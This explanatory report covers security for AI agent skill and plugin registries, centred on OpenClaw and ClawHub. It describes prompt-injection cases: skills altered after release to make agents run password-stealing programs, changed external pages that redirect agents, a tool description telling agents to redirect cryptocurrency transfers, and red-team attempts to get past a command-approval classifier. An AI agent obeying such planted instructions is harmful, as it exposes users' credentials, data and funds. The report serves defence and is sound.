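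Other projects ask newcomers to earn approval first. The agent framework pi automatically closes newcomers' issues and pull requests until a maintainer approves the contributor. Hashimoto's *Vouch* (2026), written for the terminal program Ghostty, keeps one list of people whom trusted members have vouched for and another of people they have denounced. Each project decides who qualifies and what the lists control. Projects can read one another's lists, which saves a known contributor from starting again but can spread one project's mistake to others that use its list. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental.

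GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that such restrictions do most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith. Bathija found that OpenClaw's maintainers accepted 8.2% of first-timers' pull requests, compared with 18.6% for people who had opened more than five. At that rate, a project that turned all first-timers away would lose about one accepted change for every twelve pull requests it no longer had to read. It would also lose some future maintainers. Steinberger initially ignored Koc, who then got his attention through security work and is now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation.

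Experienced maintainers disagree about whether reviewing contributed code is still worth the effort. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the Apache DataFusion query engine, used to give newcomers priority. In October he wrote that his review comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and that he would concentrate on people who use the software (Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*). He later reported that DataFusion's open pull requests had risen from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October (Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*).

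Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library, is more hopeful than Lamb. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and says the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year (de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). His experience may differ from Lamb's because his project is smaller and attracts fewer people looking for something to fix.

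Limiting outside contributions is a better way to manage the volume of submissions than to prevent attacks. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that projects already trusted. Limiting contributions from strangers would help with such attacks only indirectly, by leaving maintainers more time to review one another's work.

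When a pull request contains a useful idea but unwelcome code, Tindle suggests that a maintainer can close it, write the feature independently and credit the contributor as a co-author. This could suit the command-running tool, for example, if the maintainers want the feature but prefer to write the security-sensitive parts themselves.

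## How can users know that the reviewed version is the one that runs?

A review by a maintainer or a scanner covers particular files at a particular time. The agent may not use those files until weeks later. If ClawHub checked version 1.0 of the office manager's minutes skill in May, the result applies to the files she uploaded then.

Several things can change after a skill is reviewed, and no single safeguard covers them all. The developer can publish a new version, or somebody else can take over the developer's account. A program that the skill depends on can get a new release, and a web page that the skill tells the agent to read can get new text. The catalogue entry can also start pointing to a different folder while keeping its name and install count.

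### New versions of a familiar skill

To catch bad updates, ClawHub scans every new version of a skill, which OpenClaw says amounts to thousands of scans a day. Before downloading a community skill or update, the user's copy of OpenClaw also checks that release's status in the registry. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the program refuses releases that ClawHub has blocked or labelled malicious. If the label is "Review", it prints a link to the audit and continues the installation, so someone who updates every skill at once can install a doubtful release without reading the audit.

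In July 2026, an attacker on skills.sh changed skills after people had begun to install them. The attacker had copied a family of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them under a similar publisher name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the skill files were still faithful copies when the first installs appeared on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that got agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. The listings kept their names and install counts, and that day they reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.

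Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, noticed the skills on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then, the registry's own counter on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. That total can include the same person more than once, because Vercel counts installs rather than people and one person might have installed several of the skills together. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the malware reached.

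The altered skills stayed up for three weeks. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outsiders, including an Amazon scanning service, identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour.

Pinning a skill to an exact version would have protected some users. On ClawHub, a user can do this by adding `--version` to the install command, and that version stays in place until the next update. A user who had pinned a Paperclip skill to its 5 July files would have avoided the 11 July change, but one who first installed and pinned it on 12 July would have pinned the malware.

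### A hash check, step by step

Whoever controls the files can publish different ones under the same version number. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, is a short string calculated from the file itself. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one.

Suppose the minutes skill includes a settings file that controls whether the agent may send minutes outside the company. The file contains one word, "false". The reviewer calculates the file's hash and records it somewhere the skill's author cannot edit. When a colleague installs the skill, her computer calculates the hash of the file it received and compares it with the recorded hash.

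| When | Content of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At review | false | fcbcf165908dd18a | Recorded |
| At installation | false | fcbcf165908dd18a | Match |
| After somebody edits the file | true | b5bea41b6c623f7c | No match, so the agent should not load the skill |

These are the real hashes of the two words, with no line break after them, so anyone can repeat the check.

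A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the reviewer had, so malware that the reviewer approved will also match. The check has to cover the whole folder, because an attacker could leave the settings file unchanged and add a script next to it. If the computer compares hashes only at installation, it will miss any later edit.

OpenClaw records hashes of the files it installs. When the user runs an update, it checks the current files against those hashes. If they differ, it keeps the user's copy unless told to overwrite it. This mostly helps people who have edited their own skills. The check does not distinguish such edits from tampering, so the user has to work out who changed the files.

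Users can also install separate tools for this. ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet* page describes a community skill that detects modified, added and removed files in skill folders. The free version only gives alerts, while the paid one can quarantine a skill. ClawHub's audit labelled Signet suspicious because of its "sensitive or high-impact capabilities". Such capabilities may be unavoidable for a program that has to inspect every other skill, but they mean the user has to trust an additional powerful skill.

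### Plugin4Shell: four agents that skipped the comparison

Plugin marketplaces for coding agents often pin each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) looked up the pinned commit but never checked that the code they installed matched it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

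The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking the repository over. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an update could make a harmless plugin malicious without the victim doing anything new.

The fix is a single check after the download that stops the installation if the code does not match the pin. AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw in May and reported it in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

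The two vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's figure of "millions" refers to agents that had the flaw, not to known victims. Both this figure and the claim that customers using AIR's marketplace and filter were unaffected come from AIR itself.

A company that reviewed every plugin and pinned every commit could still have been exposed, because the agent lacked the necessary check. For the same reason, marketplaces could not fully solve the problem themselves. Users had to update the agent before they could rely on its pins. Trent advises turning off automatic plugin updates in any agent that does not complete this check.

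### Pages and programs outside the folder

A hash check covers only the files in the skill's folder, so it can't detect changes to a web page the skill depends on. In June 2026, AIR tested this weakness with a skill that offered to design a landing page for a brand and referred the agent to documentation on a site AIR controlled. The skill entered a popular marketplace through an accepted pull request, and every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. Once people were using it, AIR changed the page. The new text led agents to run a program that only sent the user's email address to AIR.

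AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed those figures and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. Even if the figures are wrong, the weakness exists, because the scanners examined only the submitted files and other researchers had already demonstrated the same gap. The original report, *The Story of Skills* by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, appeared on 22 June. Three months later, Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the skill's file still publicly available on GitHub.

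None of this required a change to the skill's own files, so its hash would have matched throughout and any signature on it would have stayed valid.

A link can also become dangerous without any ill intent from the skill's author. People who write documentation often use made-up web addresses as examples. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that in September the firm Manifold Security found 349 agent skills containing placeholder addresses that redirected to scams. The redirects were cloaked, showing the scam to some visitors but not others. A registry that rechecks links could therefore get a harmless page while a user's agent gets the harmful one.

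This problem is older than agent skills. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, cited by Koc and colleagues, found that developers could change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

The best remedy is to copy the outside text into the skill's folder, where a review and a hash can cover it. This works for a style guide or a set of installation instructions, but not for share prices or today's calendar, which are useful only when current.

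The programs that a skill installs also need fixed versions. If the minutes skill tells the agent to install the latest version of a document converter, each user gets whichever release is newest that day. The office manager can instead specify one version and record its hash, and do the same for the programs the converter relies on. She then has to watch for security fixes and update the versions and hashes, or her users will keep running a converter with known flaws.

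### Accounts and names

Pinning helps if an attacker takes over a publisher's account, because the old files stay in place. It does little for new users, who see the publisher's familiar name on a release the attacker wrote. In earlier research that it calls SkillJacking, AIR says takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents, though both numbers are again its own.

Some registries verify that a publisher's account belongs to the organisation it names. This makes impersonation harder, but an attacker who steals the account also gets its verified status. In OpenClaw, skills from official ClawHub publishers also skip the check that makes the user's copy refuse malicious or blocked releases. This exemption makes those accounts especially valuable to attackers, so applying the check to every publisher would be safer.

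Registries also reserve names to stop strangers from using them. In February 2026 somebody published a malicious skill called "clawhub" on ClawHub, posing as the registry's own command-line program. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant called "clawdhub1" still active, with nearly 100 installs.

ClawHub's current rules prohibit impersonation and registering names in bad faith. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, an organisation can ask staff to reserve a name, transfer it to the rightful owner or quarantine it, but must supply evidence that is safe to post in public.

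Reserving "clawhub" would have stopped the first malicious skill but not the second, and nobody can reserve every plausible misspelling. TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty packages that somebody appeared to be using to reserve names for future attacks.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a release. The publisher keeps this key secret and makes a matching key public. Signing software creates the signature from the private key and the hash of the release, and anyone can check the result with the public key. An attacker who alters the files can calculate a new hash but cannot create a valid signature without the private key. Users can therefore download the files from anywhere, as long as they get the public key from a source they trust.

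A valid signature on the minutes skill means that somebody with the office manager's private key, possibly a thief, signed exactly those files. It does not mean the skill is safe, since a criminal can sign malware and an honest author can sign a skill that asks for too much access. It also does not prove that the release is current, because an attacker could offer an old version with a known flaw and a signature that is still valid.

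Provenance is evidence of who published a release and which source it was built from. OpenClaw distinguishes between a source that ClawHub has established itself and one that the publisher has only declared. For an established source, the `verify` command gives a link to the exact commit. A declared source address stays in the raw data, and OpenClaw does not present it as verified.

A package can be accurately linked to a source repository and still contain code that isn't in it. For the second of the PyPI packages, the Paperclip attacker set up a public repository with harmless-looking code and published the package through an authenticated workflow. Zenity Labs found that the workflow had published a file the attacker had uploaded separately, rather than one built from the visible code. The record correctly identified the workflow, but reading the repository would not have revealed the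 malware.

Skills are easier to check than most packages. Most skills consist only of text, so nothing needs to be built and the published files should be identical to those in the repository. A registry or user can check this by comparing the files' hashes.

### Skill Cards and the missing signature

ClawScan produces a Skill Card for each skill, following an open specification from NVIDIA. The card lists the publisher, the skill's abilities, ClawScan's findings and where the files came from. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description. Koc and colleagues trace the idea for the card to the documents that some AI developers publish about their models and datasets.

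Users can read the card on the skill's page or by running `openclaw skills verify` with the `--card` option. A colleague of the office manager might first check that the publisher and version are the ones she expects. If the card links to a verified source, she can also compare the files there with her own.

The `verify` command retrieves the stored scan instead of starting a new one, so its result may predate the discovery of a new kind of malware.

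In May 2026, ClawHub's design ended with signing, after the scan, the verdict and the card, but Koc and colleagues marked that step "proposed, not yet implemented". OpenClaw's current *Skills CLI* documentation covers exact versions, recorded hashes and source links, but no signature check. NVIDIA's own scheme for verified skills requires a signature as well as scanning, review and a card.

Without signatures, users depend on ClawHub's servers for both the skill and the evidence about it. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace a skill along with its verdict and card, and a new user would have nothing independent to compare them with. Signing would make this harder if ClawHub kept the private key on a separate system and each user's copy of OpenClaw checked the signature before loading the skill.

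## What limits the damage after installation?

The harm a bad skill can do depends on how much access it gets once installed. A signature only shows who published it. A framework can treat extensions as trusted code, with the same access as the framework itself, or confine them to the files, commands and network addresses they need. Trusting them is simpler and breaks nothing, but one bad extension can then reach everything the framework can. OpenClaw trusts extensions by default and offers several ways to confine them.

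### Plugins as trusted code

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, holds the user's settings, passwords and connections to messaging apps. Code plugins run inside it, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells users to "treat them as trusted code". This puts plugins inside OpenClaw's trust boundary, the line between what a project trusts and what it defends against. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records an advisory clarifying that plugins can run commands by design. OpenClaw also uses the boundary to judge vulnerability reports.

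A malicious code plugin can read every password the Gateway holds, rewrite the settings that restrict other extensions, and start programs without asking. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the Gateway runs outside the sandbox. OpenClaw also has no built-in check on the user's machine that blocks dangerous code during installation. Users can supply their own program to allow, warn about or block each plugin or skill, including those from ClawHub.

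OpenClaw gives the same advice about skill folders. An edit to SKILL.md can take effect on the agent's next turn, so anyone who can write to the folder can change the agent's instructions mid-conversation. But a skill can act only through the agent's tools, so restricting the tools also restricts the skill.

### Separate machines and sandboxes

The simplest protection is to keep the agent away from anything worth stealing. OpenClaw designs each Gateway for one trusted operator. It tells people who don't trust one another to use separate Gateways and passwords, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate computers. Running the agent on a separate computer protects the files on the user's main one, but a malicious skill can still misuse any mailbox the user connects to the agent.

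Docker (2026) offers a small virtual machine for running OpenClaw. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds the API keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. A malicious skill can't steal the keys, though it may still be able to use the services they give access to while it runs.

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the default container has no network access, cannot change its system files and runs without administrator rights. Its workspace is separate from the agent's usual one. The user can share more folders with the container, but OpenClaw blocks those that commonly hold credentials, such as `.ssh`.

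OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". Users can allow particular tools to run outside it. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can read the conversations of an agent inside it, so instructions planted in those conversations could reach an agent with more access.

No sandbox helps if a skill persuades the user to paste a command into their own terminal, as ClawHavoc did on Macs.

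### One note-taking skill with two sets of permissions

Suppose someone publishes a malicious version of the minutes skill, with a script that looks for passwords. The legitimate version needs access only to a folder of notes and the address of the company wiki, where it posts the finished minutes.

In the first case, the skill runs with OpenClaw's default settings. In the second, the office manager gives the skill its own agent. That agent's tools run in a container with access only to the notes folder, a network filter allows connections only to the wiki, and the agent has no email or messaging tools.

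| What the malicious version tries | Full access | One folder and one web address |
|---|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | Yes | Yes |
| Change or delete the notes | Yes | Yes, if it can write to the folder |
| Read saved passwords, SSH keys and other documents | Yes | No |
| Send data to the attacker's server | Yes | No |
| Leak the notes through the wiki | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can read what it posts there |
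| Email the notes to the attacker | Yes, if the agent has a mailbox | No |
| Start again whenever the computer starts | Yes | No, unless someone later runs a file it left in the folder |
| Put false decisions in the minutes | Yes | Yes |

If a skill that writes meeting minutes can open only one folder of notes, it can steal only those notes rather than everything the user can open. This confinement doesn't make the minutes trustworthy, because the skill must still be allowed to write them.

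The choice of permitted address matters too. Docker warns that its network filter restricts where programs can connect but doesn't inspect what they send. If that address were GitHub instead of a private wiki, an attacker could have the notes uploaded to their own repository.

Removing the email and messaging tools is essential, because the agent could otherwise follow instructions in SKILL.md to send the notes itself. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can send to any messaging service the user has configured, not just the one where the conversation started.

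### Declared permissions

To confine every extension this way, someone has to write down what each one needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate this for MCP servers, which are easier to confine than skills because each runs as its own program. It gives every server a manifest, modelled on Android's app permissions, that lists general abilities such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves a particular folder or address, and a container blocks everything else.

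The team had OpenAI models write manifests for 296 of the most popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need to make outgoing connections and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57% need both. A warning that a server "can read files and use the network" would therefore appear on most honest servers, and users would learn much more from one that names the specific folder and address.

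The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few developers' replies. The team sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and 74% did not reply. The percentages imply that 17 developers accepted their manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. Excluding the last four gives 17 out of 21, which is the published figure. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic manifests matched 96.4% of the researchers' 816 individual decisions, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out an ability the server needed. If the container enforced those manifests, part of the server would stop working, which is safer than granting too much access but would annoy users.

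To test enforcement, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server designed to steal an SSH key. It succeeded when unconfined. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it could not read the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and the system blocked nine attacks. One of these came from a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address.

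The attacks it missed needed no forbidden access. For example, a server that told the time had a description instructing the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The time server stayed within its permissions, and a different, legitimate server would have made the transfer. Badhe and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent combines individually harmless skills into a workflow that leaks data.

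For these tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand, and a tester approved the permissions. The results therefore show what correct permissions can stop, but not what ordinary users would grant. The system also downloads and installs each server before it restricts network access, so code that runs during installation may briefly have an open connection.

Confinement added less than a millisecond to each operation on average, and usually a few tenths of a second to server startup, so speed is not a good reason to avoid it.

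### File boundaries and network traffic

Other protections are for non-malicious code that receives dangerous input. Suppose malicious text on a web page gets the agent to save the minutes as `../../.ssh/config`. Each `..` means "go up one folder", so a plugin that doesn't check the path would write outside its workspace.

OpenClaw's file library, fs-safe, refuses such paths and checks for links that lead out of the permitted folder. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes it as a guardrail for trusted code, "not a sandbox". A malicious plugin can avoid these checks by not using the library. OpenClaw wants avoiding fs-safe to eventually count against a plugin's standing on ClawHub, though developers may have innocent reasons for not using it.

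By default, the agent's tool for applying patches can change files only in the workspace. Its tools for reading, writing and editing files have no such limit unless the user turns it on.

Network requests have a similar problem. A framework can check a web address before fetching it, but the computer looks up the address again when it connects. An attacker can redirect the address from a public website to a private machine on the user's network between the two lookups. OpenClaw's Proxyline sends the framework's web traffic through a proxy, which can check the destination when it connects.

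Proxyline only directs traffic to a proxy, which has to do the blocking. OpenClaw doesn't supply the proxy, so the user must run one and write its rules. The command `openclaw proxy validate` tests whether the proxy allows a public website and blocks a test server on the user's own machine.

According to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, some connections can bypass Proxyline, including those made by separate programs. A skill's script is a separate program, so the malicious minutes script could ignore the proxy and connect directly. Stopping it requires a barrier outside OpenClaw, such as a Docker sandbox, which blocks any outside connection that doesn't go through the sandbox's own proxy.

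### Approving commands, and prompt fatigue

OpenClaw can also control individual commands. Its *Permission modes* describes five settings: block all commands, run only those on a list, run those on the list and ask a person about the rest, run those on the list and have a model review the rest, or run everything. Running everything is the default on the user's own machine.

Approving a command doesn't limit what it does. If the user approves `python3 minutes.py`, the script can change any file that the user's account can change. OpenClaw tries to identify the script and refuses to run it if the file changes after approval, but *Exec approvals* describes this check as "best-effort". On computers paired with the Gateway, an optional setting automatically permits programs that installed skills refer to. This saves work but gives skill authors some influence over the list of permitted programs.

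Asking users for approval also works badly when it happens too often, a problem called prompt fatigue. OpenClaw describes users who get more prompts than they can read and switch them off within minutes. Users who leave the prompts on may approve them without reading.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

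Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier check each action. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Even so, the gap is large enough that asking a person about every command looks like a weak defence. But Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic brought in to attack the classifier, still got 7% of its synthetic attacks past it after Anthropic had made improvements.

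OpenClaw's version is also called auto. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, commands that match the user's rules run immediately, and a model reviews the others. At launch, the model could approve a single low-risk command and had to refer anything doubtful to a person. It can now also approve medium-risk commands, or refuse a command and give the agent a reason. After three refusals in a row on the Gateway, a person decides.

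At launch, the reviewing model received the command, its folder and some technical details, but not the contents of any script. A harmful `minutes.py` could therefore look routine.

### Defaults, and the work they break

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the framework's defaults "conservative", which is fair for access by strangers. On most messaging services, an unknown person who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The defaults for what the agent can do are much looser, with the sandbox off and commands running without prompts.

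Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and restricts its network access. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the services NemoClaw permits by default and says the operator must approve any others. The list includes GitHub and Telegram, either of which could carry stolen data.

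The main objection to tighter defaults is that they stop legitimate skills from working. In OpenClaw's default container, a skill can't download the packages it needs, and Node, which runs many JavaScript programs, isn't installed. API keys also have to be set up again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for similar reasons.

OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on the workspace had brought complaints from users, while looser ones risked security incidents. Steinberger called balancing the two "a hard game". The project has responded by offering stricter settings and letting users choose. When it introduced the auto setting, the project said it would consider making auto the default for more people if it proved useful, but wanted to protect users "without taking away operator choice". The default in November was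 still to run everything.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that allowed almost any command. If OpenClaw asked about every command by default, many of its users would probably turn the prompts off too.

That argument is weaker against a sandbox, which interrupts people only when a task needs something it blocks. OpenClaw has an intermediate setting that sandboxes group chats and other side conversations but leaves the owner's main chat on the host. This limits what a stranger in a group chat can make the agent do, but a malicious skill the owner uses in the main chat would still have full access.

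## What happens when a bad skill or a flaw is reported?

A sandbox can contain a bad skill on one computer, but other people can keep installing it until the registry takes it down. People who find a malicious skill on ClawHub report it to the registry, whose moderators can hide it and ban its publisher. A flaw in OpenClaw itself is reported to the project's maintainers, usually in private, and they have to fix the code and get users to update.

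Under ClawHub's rules, a flaw in an honest skill should be reported to the skill's publisher and gets neither treatment, because the registry doesn't maintain or patch other people's code. For example, if a badly named file could trick the minutes skill's script into running a command, whoever noticed this should write to the office manager. If she has lost interest in the skill, nobody else is responsible for fixing it.

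### From a report to a ban

Any signed-in user can report a skill or plugin on ClawHub, for example for impersonating a company or giving suspicious installation instructions. In February 2026, ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. The November rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, don't give a number. They call for specific reports and state that abusing the reporting system can lead to action against the reporter's account. Attackers therefore no longer know how many false reports would hide a good skill, but honest users also don't know how many reports would hide a malicious one, or whether reports alone ever do.

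Scanner results can also cause skills to be hidden. Under ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* rules from May, a "malicious" result from static analysis automatically put the publisher under a moderation hold, which hid all of their skills. Anything they uploaded later also started out hidden. A "suspicious" result had neither effect.

Holding the whole account works well against someone like the ClawHub user behind 314 malicious skills, because one detection hides them all. It is hard on an honest publisher, though. If the office manager had ten skills and the scanner misread a line in one, all ten would be hidden. An administrator could lift the hold with a single command, but the misread skill would stay hidden as long as its own scan result stood. By June, OpenClaw's rules allowed a hold on a single listing as well as on a publisher, and no longer specified which findings would trigger a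 hold.

ClawHub can also quarantine or revoke a release. The registry doesn't explain how these differ, and OpenClaw in both cases advises users not to install the release until its owner resolves the problem or moderators restore it. The owner can download the scan results for the blocked version, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number.

Since June, ClawHub has added automatic action against accounts. It checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, and those who reach the threshold for a possible ban can get an automatic warning. If the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a moderator. The rules don't specify how long the deadline is or define the signs of abuse, though weaker signs don't count towards automatic action. Banned publishers can appeal through an online form, whereas in May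 they had to email the project's security address.

### Wrongly flagged authors

The scanner's false alarms take up much of the moderators' time. In one month of spring 2026, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues, according to OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. About 460 were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked suspicious. If each request took ten minutes, together they took nearly 80 hours that the team could have spent on malicious skills.

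The 460 appeals equal less than 2% of the about 25,500 skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious at the end of May. That percentage isn't an error rate, because an author has to notice the label and care about it before appealing. Many wrong labels probably went unchallenged.

### Removal times and installed copies

ClawHub can act quickly on a clear report. On 17 June 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported 23 plugins that had official-looking names but didn't come from the organisations they named. Several could make payments or run commands on the user's machine. HEAL Security reports that ClawHub had unlisted all 23 by 19 June and added a formal process for disputes over names.

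Public disclosure does not always lead to quick removal. The skill with 22 megabytes of filler, for example, stayed up for weeks after JFrog described it, until Unit 42 reported it. Unit 42 doesn't say whether JFrog had also told ClawHub. The registry's moderation rules set no deadline for acting on a report.

Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already installed. The moderation rules cover listings and accounts but include nothing about warning existing users or disabling their copies. OpenClaw's check before each download blocks new installs and updates but leaves existing skill folders on users' computers.

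Deleting the folder may not be enough either. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills, disguised as automatic updaters, that set up a scheduled task on the victim's computer. The task kept the attacker's connection alive after the skill was gone. Cleaning up therefore means looking for scheduled tasks as well as planted memories, and replacing every password and key the skill could have reached.

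OpenClaw could reduce this problem by checking the status of installed skills each time it starts and warning the user about any that ClawHub has since blocked. A warning would be safer than automatic deletion because the scanners are often wrong. However, the checks would reveal to ClawHub which skills each person has installed, which some users would dislike.

### Reports about the framework

A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenClaw can send a private report through GitHub. The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw. If it is real, they fix it and publish a security advisory, a formal record of the flaw and the affected versions. Keeping the report private until the fix is ready gives users a chance to update before attackers learn the details.

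Researchers at DepthFirst found an early flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's agent. The page could make OpenClaw's control panel connect to the attacker's server and send it the user's stored access token. The attacker could then use the token to turn off safety controls and run commands on the user's computer. The flaw exposed even users whose OpenClaw accepted connections only from their own machine, because their own browser made the connection. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, OpenClaw released a fix in late January 2026, before the flaw became public on 3 February.

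That flaw is CVE-2026-25253. A CVE number identifies an entry in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, and many security tools use these numbers to warn companies about outdated software. OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories in three weeks, many without a CVE number, according to daily.dev's *OpenClaw advisory surge highlights gaps between GHSA and CVE*. The company VulnCheck tried to claim 170 of the advisories in bulk, but MITRE, which coordinates the catalogue, rejected the request as a misuse of the system. A company whose scanner looks only for CVE numbers could therefore miss a flaw that OpenClaw had already published and fixed.

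The ClawHub registry runs on the project's own servers, so the team can usually fix flaws in it without users doing anything. OpenClaw publishes these flaws only if there is evidence that they affected users or if users need to act, for example by changing a password. Outsiders therefore can't count how many serious flaws ClawHub has had.

### 1,309 reports in less than four months

OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or nearly 12 a day. The project published the totals and the figures for critical reports, and subtraction gives the rest:

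| Severity shown on GitHub | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) | 28 |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) | 28 |

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. That is probably true, but the 87% figure may exaggerate it. When a report describes a real bug but overstates the danger, OpenClaw's maintainers keep it open and narrow the claimed impact. If they also lowered its severity on GitHub, a report that arrived as critical and proved partly right would no longer be in the top row.

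"Invalid" may also cover reports of real flaws. OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, a set of instructions for sorting reports, lets maintainers close duplicates and reports of bugs they fixed before any release contained them, and the 746 invalid reports may include some of these.

The volume of reports was still a serious burden. At half an hour each, the reports closed as invalid would have taken about 370 hours to review. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from earlier in the spring, Steinberger said that many reports seemed to come from AI agents but that people still had to inspect them, because automated systems couldn't yet settle every case.

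By 15 May OpenClaw had published 602 advisories, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), 67 more than about two weeks earlier. Many of the flaws are related. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 advisories up to 15 April and placed 77 of them in the code that decides which commands may run. The paper traces these 77 to one mistaken assumption, that OpenClaw can tell what a command will do from its text. The hypothetical command-running tool that let `bash` start a forbidden program had the same weakness.

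Reports are much more reliable when people check them first. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under this programme. The audit produced 27 private advisories and 24 confirmed flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's September post. Two were high severity and none were critical. In one recurring problem, an agent working on a long task could keep using access that its owner had withdrawn.

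A report can be good even when AI helped produce it. Trail of Bits used AI in its search, and the security company AISLE says its AI system found 15 of the first 73 flaws that OpenClaw disclosed, more than any other source at the time.

### What counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers sort reports using SECURITY.md, which sets out the project's trust boundary. Steinberger calls it a triage tool, "not a magical sandbox". Maintainers first ask whether the attacker would need to already have access that OpenClaw treats as trusted. They then check whether the bug is in a released version and whether the report shows someone getting past a real boundary. Finally, they consider what users would lose if the bug were fixed.

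A common complaint is that plugins can run code. Under OpenClaw's security policy, in a copy from March 2026, such reports are easy to close because OpenClaw trusts installed plugins. A report that an attacker could load a plugin without logging in would be valid, because the owner never chose to trust that plugin.

The written boundary can also support a report that looks weak. In May, OpenClaw confirmed that an agent could get around the limits on which settings it may change. Only the owner could use the feature involved, which could make the report look weak. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that the maintainers kept the severity at high and fixed the flaw, because OpenClaw's security model doesn't trust the language model even when it works for the owner.

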